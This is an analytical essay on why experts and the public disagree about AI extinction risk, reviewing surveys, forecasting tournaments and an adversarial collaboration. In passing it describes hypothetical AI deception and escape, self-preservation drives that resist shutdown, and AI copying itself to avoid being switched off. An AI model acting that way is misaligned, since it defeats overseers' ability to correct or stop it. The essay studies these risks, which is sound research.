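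Other disagreements don't fit any of the five kinds. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments about existential risk because he thinks they make no testable predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, describes in some detail how an AI system might deceive its operators and escape. The models labelled one root of their disagreement factual and the other causal, but Koçak and colleagues interpret it as partly a dispute about what counts as evidence. They acknowledge that their categories don't separate such disputes from ordinary ones. In Schoenfield's terms, the two men may have different epistemic standards, in which case more facts might not lead them to agree.

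Speakers also left many of their evaluative premises unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models filled these in by inferring what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. This helps, but these premises are often ones that nobody would reject. In Harari's case, the models added that destroying the foundations of human society would be very bad. Such premises count toward the evaluative share even though opponents would agree with them. The models may never add a more contentious value, such as how much risk of extinction is worth taking to cure cancer, because an argument that the risk is small makes sense without it.

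The result also depends on which conclusions the researchers compared. They compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk, so these conclusions were mostly about how large or controllable the risk is. It isn't surprising that people who disagree about the size of a risk also disagree about forecasts and causes. Values would probably matter more in a comparison of views about what to do, such as whether governments should slow AI development. The researchers found 157 conclusions about AI regulation and governance but did not compare them in this way.

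The podcast also limits the results. Fridman chooses the guests, and what they say to a large audience may not be what persuaded them. An executive who privately accepts some risk to humanity in return for beating a competitor is unlikely to say so in an interview. Still, forecasters with opposing views who spent months discussing AI risk in another project also differed mainly over forecasts and causes. The result is therefore less likely to be only a product of podcasts or language models, although both studies were mainly about how large the risk is.

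### Are the unconcerned missing something?

If experts disagree mainly about how AI will behave, one side may simply know more about it. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future AI systems won't have their own goals, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control.

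The same division appears among the podcast guests. Optimists often argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because humans design it and it doesn't evolve. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that leave no place for humans.

Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Participants who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared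 with 41% of the rest.

One explanation is that many sceptics lack relevant knowledge. Someone who has never considered why an AI might resist being switched off could reasonably assume that switching it off would be easy, and might become more worried after hearing the argument. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The other reading is that people who are already worried go into AI safety and learn its vocabulary there. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, but their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing with that statement was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. A small group of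 worried specialists could produce much of a correlation that weak. A more informative test would be whether the pattern holds among academics who don't work on safety.

Sceptics may also have heard enough to decide that the subject isn't worth studying. Few astronomers can explain what astrologers mean by a planet's "dignity", but that isn't why they reject astrology. A sceptic could add that the most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about machine learning itself, so they could be accused of ignorance too.

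The survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. After reading, participants were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the first interpretation, because just 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and people can't learn a field from a few minutes' reading.

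People can also accept an idea without being familiar with the term for it. About half of the participants (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence. At least one in seven must therefore have accepted something close to the idea without knowing more than its name.

Both readings are probably partly true. Researchers could separate them by measuring students' concern before they specialise and following them for several years, or by giving a randomly chosen group a full course on AI safety. Until someone does this, safety researchers should be wary of assuming that their critics disagree because they haven't read enough.

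### Do the public and experts want different things?

A gap between experts and the public might seem more likely to be about values, because the public will live with technologies that experts build. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative they would be. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood of 25 does not mean a 25% chance.

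They also estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall judgement.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Average risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Average overall judgement | −4 | −20 |
| Effect of one extra point of risk on the overall judgement | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Effect of one extra point of benefit on the overall judgement | +0.62 | +0.70 |

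Experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In their overall judgements, experts also gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave them only about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues see this difference in weighting as a second gap between the groups. It looks like a difference in values, since two people who agreed about a technology's risks and benefits could still disagree about whether they wanted it.

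However, the weights explain almost none of the gap in the average overall judgement. In the statistical model, a person's overall judgement equals a baseline plus their weighted risk and benefit ratings. Applying the experts' baseline and weights to the public's average ratings gives −20, which is the public's actual average. The experts put less weight on risk, but their baseline is also lower (−10 against −4), and the two differences cancel out. So the public is more negative because it expects more risk and less benefit.

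It's also unclear whether the weights measure values. The researchers inferred them by comparing people who gave different ratings, and did not ask anyone to trade a risk against a benefit. The public might also have counted as "risk" some harms that experts considered separately or not at all.

The ratings of individual developments also suggest that the public and experts disagree more about forecasts than about values. Members of the public thought it fairly likely that humans will no longer be able to control AI in ten years (+18), while experts thought it fairly unlikely (−24). Both groups judged it about equally bad (−46 and −51). Across all 71 developments, the two groups' average ratings were more closely correlated for how good or bad a development would be (0.86) than for how likely it was (0.73).

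One result shows why these ratings should be interpreted cautiously. The public gave AI destroying humanity an average of −43, while experts gave it −81. (The paper's discussion says the public was more negative, but its figures show the opposite.) This gap is unlikely to mean that ordinary Germans mind the end of humanity only about half as much as AI researchers do. The median participant finished the survey in under ten minutes, and some participants may have avoided the ends of the scale or answered without much thought. Brauner and colleagues say that the ratings capture quick emotional reactions more than careful judgements.

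### What the public said in 2023

People's explanations of their views can show how they connect forecasts with priorities. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans and found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes its follow-up survey with new participants, 342 of whom disagreed and explained why in their own words.

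The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems mattered more. They also said that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%), that it was not a threat yet (21.6%), that humans would keep it under control (8.8%) and that it had benefits (8.8%). Some gave more than one reason.

"Other problems matter more" often depended on a forecast, although it sounds like a statement of values. One respondent expected environmental change to cause extinction long before AI could. Others pointed out that wars and pandemics were already happening. Someone who thinks climate change is more important because it will kill people sooner may share all the values of someone who puts AI first. The coding doesn't distinguish that position from a difference in values, such as the view that preventing suffering today matters more than preventing extinction later.

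The statement also combined several claims. A person could reject it because she thought AI would not cause extinction, thought nuclear war was worse, or disliked the comparison. Some respondents who disagreed still wanted careful monitoring of AI. The experts in Field were similarly hard to divide into two camps. Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

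These explanations are now dated. One person wrote that AI seemed far from dangerous because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and people who said "not yet" in 2023 may have changed their minds. The sample was also not representative of the United States. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree and may make up a plausible reason when asked. If they were persuaded that this reason was mistaken, they might still disagree.

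### How to recognise a dispute about values

The best way to find out whether a dispute is about values is to have both sides assume the same forecasts and see whether they still disagree. Suppose one person wants to delay a powerful AI system by ten years and another wants to release it now. A researcher could ask both to assume that releasing it now carries a 2% risk of human extinction but would save 20 million lives over those ten years, and that a delay would cut the risk to 1%. If they now agree, their original disagreement was about forecasts. If they still disagree, they probably differ over values, such as how much to sacrifice for people who haven't been born yet.

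The researcher would need to ask a follow-up question, because people don't always accept the scenario's assumptions. The person who wants to release the system may believe, without saying so, that a competitor would release a worse one during the delay. That belief is another forecast, and the researcher should add it to the scenario before concluding anything about values.

Another test is whether somebody's position changes when their forecast does. If a woman supports a ban on advanced AI because she thinks it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and new evidence lowers her estimate to 1%, she should at least reconsider the ban. If she still supports it just as strongly, she may have another reason, such as a belief that companies have no right to impose even a small risk on people who never agreed to it. Many critics of AI could hold that view while sharing the companies' forecasts.

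Values may also influence forecasts. The participants in Field who wanted people to build artificial general intelligence soon mostly agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it built mostly disagreed (1.8). The first group may want it soon because they think AI is easy to control, or they may believe they could control it because they want it soon. A survey that asks both questions only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

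Two people can disagree entirely about forecasts without either having reasoned badly. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades by improving it. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to writing extremely complex software and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Turbojets did become safe, and nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The two men disagree about which comparison is more relevant to superintelligent AI, which doesn't exist yet and so has no track record to show who is right. A permissivist could say that both views are reasonable given the evidence.

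This doesn't excuse every forecast. One of the people who rejected the 2023 statement argued that companies can clearly control exactly what their AI does, because most AI products filter out illegal or sexual content. Anyone could have checked this at the time and found that users regularly got around the filters. LeCun's forecast is harder to dismiss, but people can also partly check it before any catastrophe. He expects AI to improve gradually, with engineers adding safeguards at each step, so people can observe whether the safeguards are keeping up.

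## How do people in the AI risk debate treat those who disagree with them?

Most of the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues compared never had to answer one another. People may behave differently when an opponent can reply. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict important events, has twice given people who disagree about AI risk several weeks to change each other's minds, and few estimates changed much.

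### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, usually political ones a few months ahead. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

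The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

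Readers of the results soon suggested why the disagreement had persisted. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. He doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. These explanations are informational in the sense of the paths to persistence model, since they imply that better-informed people would have agreed more, an idea that FRI tested in its next project.

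### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would bring them closer. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of that group. The researchers looked for people on both sides who could explain their views well and work with opponents, so both groups were probably more cooperative than typical people in the debate.

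Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important, along with other material on AI risk. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Members of the two groups argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. A moderator usually joined the calls, and moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. Participants were therefore more like the people Fisher and colleagues told to argue to learn than those they told to argue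 to win.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a slightly lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. The strict definition explains only part of this gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would leave many survivors, the median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% among the concerned group.

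Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments may have contributed little to this. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six gave this policy response as their reason, though one of them mentioned thinking harder about regulation, which the discussions might have prompted. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so they can't separate the effect of the project from the effect of the news.

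People often finish adversarial collaborations without changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Several in this last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. That outcome is harder to reach when the dispute is about a single future event.

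### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers and compared each side's arguments with those its opponents attributed to it. Nine of the twelve main arguments in their lists also appear in the other side's summary. Both groups knew, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that the concerned group thinks nobody knows how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

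The three missing arguments are close to the centre of the dispute. The list of what the concerned group thought sceptics believed leaves out that 2100 is too soon, and that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. The sceptics' list leaves out the concerned group's claim that survival requires many things to go right. A person can repeat most of an opponent's arguments and still miss the assumption that makes them convincing. However, the lists are only summaries, and a few concerned participants did mention elsewhere that it takes time to bring a new technology into use.

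Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary of their report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because they themselves compared the lists and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants complained that the other group hadn't. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics as a group and three were dissatisfied, while seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied.

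Still, the simplest version of the informational explanation, that the sceptics did not know the basic arguments, looks weak. They spent about two working weeks on the subject, read what the other side recommended and questioned its experts.

### What would change their minds?

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would noticeably change somebody's view of the main dispute. Participants then forecast the most promising ones, nearly all of which should have an answer by 2030. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how likely each person would think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen, because the two possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, have to average out to that person's overall estimate.

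The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The report illustrates how this crux works with two participants it calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
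|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would move closer only if testers found nothing, which both consider more likely. Weighting the two outcomes by their probability, the researchers expect the gap to shrink by a little over one percentage point, or about 5%, almost entirely because Yael would worry less.

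Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening. Sceptics repeatedly said that they distrusted theoretical arguments and that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them, but they did not expect to see any soon.

It would be unfair to call the sceptics closed-minded for expecting to change so little. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. If she did, her expected future estimate would be above 0.1%, and she should raise her estimate now. Someone at 25% has far more room to move in both directions.

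Participants' predictions about how their own views would change may also be unreliable. Concerned forecasters often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started paying attention. One question was about AI systems killing people in two escalating incidents. When the concerned group had about ten minutes to answer, the median response was that such incidents would make them much more worried, but when they had an hour, it was that they would become less worried.

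### Whose change of mind counts?

One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. This was among the most informative questions in the project for the concerned group, whose median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if that happened. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. One sceptic, Gus, explained that these researchers think very differently, so if they couldn't persuade Gus now, there was no obvious reason to follow them later.

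The most informative question for sceptics was whether other superforecasters had become more worried, which mattered much less to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think that participants would simply copy their friends. More likely, each side assumed that something important must have happened if people with good judgement changed their minds, but the two sides disagreed about who had good judgement.

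Expert opinion may not resolve the dispute. If the five researchers announce in 2030 that they are still worried, the concerned group will take it as evidence of danger and most sceptics will not. By the study's calculation, learning whether the five are still worried should increase disagreement between a typical pair from opposite sides by about 10%.

But participants didn't always divide by group. The researchers asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five. Some participants reasoned that an AI capable of producing such growth would be powerful and therefore dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it.

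### Error or a different worldview?

Sceptics and concerned participants agreed more than their headline figures suggest. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. When the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the population and AI making people's lives miserable, the groups differed mainly on timing.

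| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

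Several sceptics also found their own estimates alarming. Gus called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. These participants seem to share the concerned group's view of how bad a catastrophe would be, which fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that values play a fairly small part in disputes about the size of the risk.

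Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so they thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely steps. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived, so they thought human survival would require a long chain of things to go right. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

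A call between Blake and Wesley, another concerned participant, shows how hard it is to tell a difference in worldview from an error. Blake doubted that existing safeguards were good enough and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how anyone could believe this and still put the risk at one in a thousand. Blake conceded it might seem inconsistent. The moderator then suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of room for possibilities nobody had thought of. Blake said this might be fair, but Wesley asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for humans.

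Wesley was accusing Blake of making a mistake by holding inconsistent beliefs. The moderator's explanation could answer that charge, because the low figure would be consistent with Blake's other beliefs if Blake strongly expected humanity to muddle through. But Wesley could then ask what justifies that expectation. Attributing a disagreement to different worldviews explains where it comes from, but doesn't show that both worldviews are reasonable.

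Participants also offered less charitable explanations. Blake, a sceptic, thought the concerned group spent too much time among like-minded people, imagining disasters that would have little to do with reality. When the survey asked for the other side's best arguments, Blake wrote some of them in the voice of a concerned participant, complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". That Blake imagined the other side saw sceptics this way suggests that the discussions had not been entirely friendly.

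James, another sceptic, gave a low estimate of the risk partly because safety researchers' estimates were high, reasoning that worried people do the work that prevents disasters. The researchers, in turn, may worry more because others worry less. James found it odd, and possibly unwise, to be more confident than the researchers that they would succeed. On this account, the researchers' concern is useful even if their forecast is too high.

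The report supports both readings. The participants' statements fit a difference in starting assumptions, and the researchers write that the groups began with different priors and then received little new evidence. On that evidence alone, a permissivist could call both groups rational. But the researchers also found that the groups largely didn't trust each other's analysis, which is hard to reconcile with each side regarding the other as an equally good guide to the truth. Some of these differences can also be tested. For example, if long theoretical arguments about new technologies have usually failed, people of any worldview have reason to trust them less.

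Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary, divided along similar lines. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI could be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the group may use long arguments because its position requires them, not because its members favor them. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the group much. This reader suggested that an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, and also suspected AI safety researchers of bias because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

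### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

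The sceptics underestimated the speed of AI progress, and some had relied on slow progress to argue that 2100 was too soon for a catastrophe. This error doesn't by itself show that they were wrong about the risk, though a concerned reader might conclude that it does. In the adversarial collaboration, most questions about AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes. A sceptic can accept that AI is improving faster than expected and still doubt that it will have the goal of killing everyone or the ability to do so.

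Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts more so. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so nobody can yet use the short-term results to decide whose view of extinction risk to trust. Many of the tournament's other questions, like most of the collaboration's cruxes, will have answers around 2030.

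FRI now also surveys a standing panel of experts about AI progress. It published the fifth round in February 2026, including superforecasters' predictions of when AI would beat their benchmark in forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment disputes FRI's description of these predictions. It objects that FRI's blog post left out nuances in the full report and that "bullish" is the wrong word for the superforecasters' view.

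### An evening at Harvard

Participants in FRI's projects had mostly made up their minds before they started. Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a less committed audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the five researchers in the crux about alignment researchers. In March 2026, he gave a short talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

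About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. But 61% of respondents didn't change their answer, and the share who changed it depended strongly on how much they already knew about the subject.

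| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

It makes sense that people who knew little about the subject moved most, since they had more to learn from an hour's discussion. Before the event, people who were less familiar with the arguments were not significantly less worried, so the result does not clearly support Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The gap appeared only afterwards, when the newcomers had become more worried than the experts.

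Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this to mean that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about the question. A fluent speaker could also have made people feel surer than they should. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no control group and no later survey to see whether the changes lasted.

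The audience was also unusual. Their median estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who come to hear about a book with that title are probably worried already. Some may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin presented objections, but the audience didn't hear from a sceptic who believed them. It would be useful to know whether a talk by someone like LeCun would move newcomers just as far in the other direction, because if so, they may be following whichever expert they heard last.

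### What public figures make of the disagreement

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think such wide disagreement among experts is a sign of an immature field. They argue that almost all the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. By contrast, the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for work behind modern AI are split. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the dangers, while Yann LeCun dismisses them.

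Yudkowsky and Soares think AI can become dangerous while the field is still immature, because companies can grow more capable systems without understanding how they work. Immaturity is usually reassuring in other fields, since people who don't understand atoms can't build a nuclear bomb. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still arguing over how the bombs worked. Disagreement among those physicists would be a reason to stop.

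On this view, there is a right answer about how dangerous AI is, but the field as a whole cannot yet establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that they have the answer. They could defend that confidence by arguing that it takes less knowledge to see that a poorly understood machine is dangerous than to make it safe. But a sceptic could argue that because the field is immature, nobody, including Yudkowsky and Soares, should be confident about what superintelligent AI would do.

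The nuclear comparison also mixes the question of how bad an event would be with the question of how likely it is. Physicists agreed about what a nuclear war would do, but not about how likely one was. AI experts might likewise agree that a superintelligent AI with hostile goals would be catastrophic but disagree about whether anyone will build one.

The page advises readers to judge the arguments for themselves and to treat explanations of why experts disagree as an afterthought, which is a sensible way to avoid naive realism. But it also says some eminent scientists dismiss the concerns without offering much of a counterargument. LeCun has offered several, and the sceptics in FRI's project produced six main ones. These arguments may all be bad, but a reader who expects none is likely to underestimate the other side.

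Some sceptics of AI risk dismiss the other side more bluntly. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risks in public, criticises an editorial in *Nature* that called concerns about AI risk fearmongering. The editorial also suggested that talk of an all-powerful AI benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The article takes no side on whether AI is dangerous, but objects that the editorial dismissed leading scientists such as Stuart Russell without comparable expertise. It argues that the stakes are high enough that even a small chance of these scientists being right deserves attention.

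People can suspect a company of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors, or of playing down its dangers to avoid regulation. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) blames vested interests, mostly financial ones, for motivated reasoning and groupthink in the debate. It also describes some of the variety of opinion as competition between visions of what AI is and what it means for society. These explanations are compatible, since someone may adopt a vision for financial gain and then sincerely believe it.

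A writer for Vox came closer to treating disagreement as legitimate. After describing two well-informed people who differ about how fast AI will improve, the writer concluded that experts can reach "perfectly reasonable yet contradictory conclusions". The writer then asked how someone who knows less can work out which of the two is right. The writer evidently thought that both people had reasoned well and that the question still had a correct answer. The disagreement task gives respondents no way to express both views together.

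### What a failure to update can mean

FRI's participants clearly treated AI catastrophe as something that will or won't happen, since they accepted a detailed definition of it and made forecasts about what would be evidence for it. They may not have seen its probability as equally definite. Gus thought long-term forecasts were very unreliable, and Stella, on the concerned side, called one of their own forecasts a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

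If a sceptic starts at 0.1%, argues with the concerned group for 80 hours and finishes at 0.1%, her forecasts don't show why she didn't move. She might think her opponents are reasoning badly. She might think the evidence makes both 0.1% and 20% reasonable, so that someone else's preference for 20% gives her little reason to change. Or she might think nobody can assign a meaningful probability to such an event and see no point in replacing one arbitrary number with another. She could also worry about what other superforecasters would think of her if she changed sides.

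Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side and how satisfied they were with the other group, but neither question shows whether participants saw the disagreement as error or as legitimate difference. A sceptic may describe the concerned group's arguments perfectly and enjoy the discussions while thinking that the whole group is mistaken. Finding out would require asking her directly whether a careful person with the same evidence could reasonably put the risk at 20%.

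A change of mind also doesn't show whether someone sees disagreement as error or as legitimate difference. A newcomer at Harvard who went from 50% to 70% may have believed that the question has a right answer and that Soares had brought her closer to it. She may equally have thought that any number was a matter of opinion, and found his opinion more appealing than her original one.

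## How can beliefs about disagreement change the numbers that experts give?

A forecaster who thinks her opponents are mistaken and one who thinks the question has no answer may both keep their original estimates after a long discussion. But their beliefs could have affected the numbers earlier, when they decided whether to answer, what the question meant and which figure to give. Surveys about AI provide direct evidence for some of these effects. The evidence for others comes from other subjects, and a few are only plausible.

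The most useful case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading AI venues about the future of the field. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably severe and permanent at 18.3% on average. Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

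### Who answers

Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe may leave the question blank. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, as saying that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Anyone who applies that standard to extinction has little reason to offer a percentage. Very worried people may also refuse. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes Yudkowsky as rejecting "a polite percentage". If people at both ends of the debate refuse, it isn't obvious whether their absence raises or lowers the average.

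Researchers who start the AI Impacts survey rarely skip questions about extinction, though. Two parts of the 2023 survey mentioned extinction, and 97% of respondents answered one and 95% the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. In the latest edition, 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents (94%) answered a question about extinction. Either few of them think the question is unanswerable, or those who do give a number anyway.

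About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gives two good replies in the FAQ. First, the 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Second, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also found, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that most groups responded at similar rates, though women took part at only about two-thirds of the overall rate.

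These replies make it unlikely that worried people alone produced the 5%. They do less to rule out a shortage of respondents who think nobody can forecast the future of AI, since the invitation told such people what the survey was about. It's plausible that they stay away, but the response rates can't show it.

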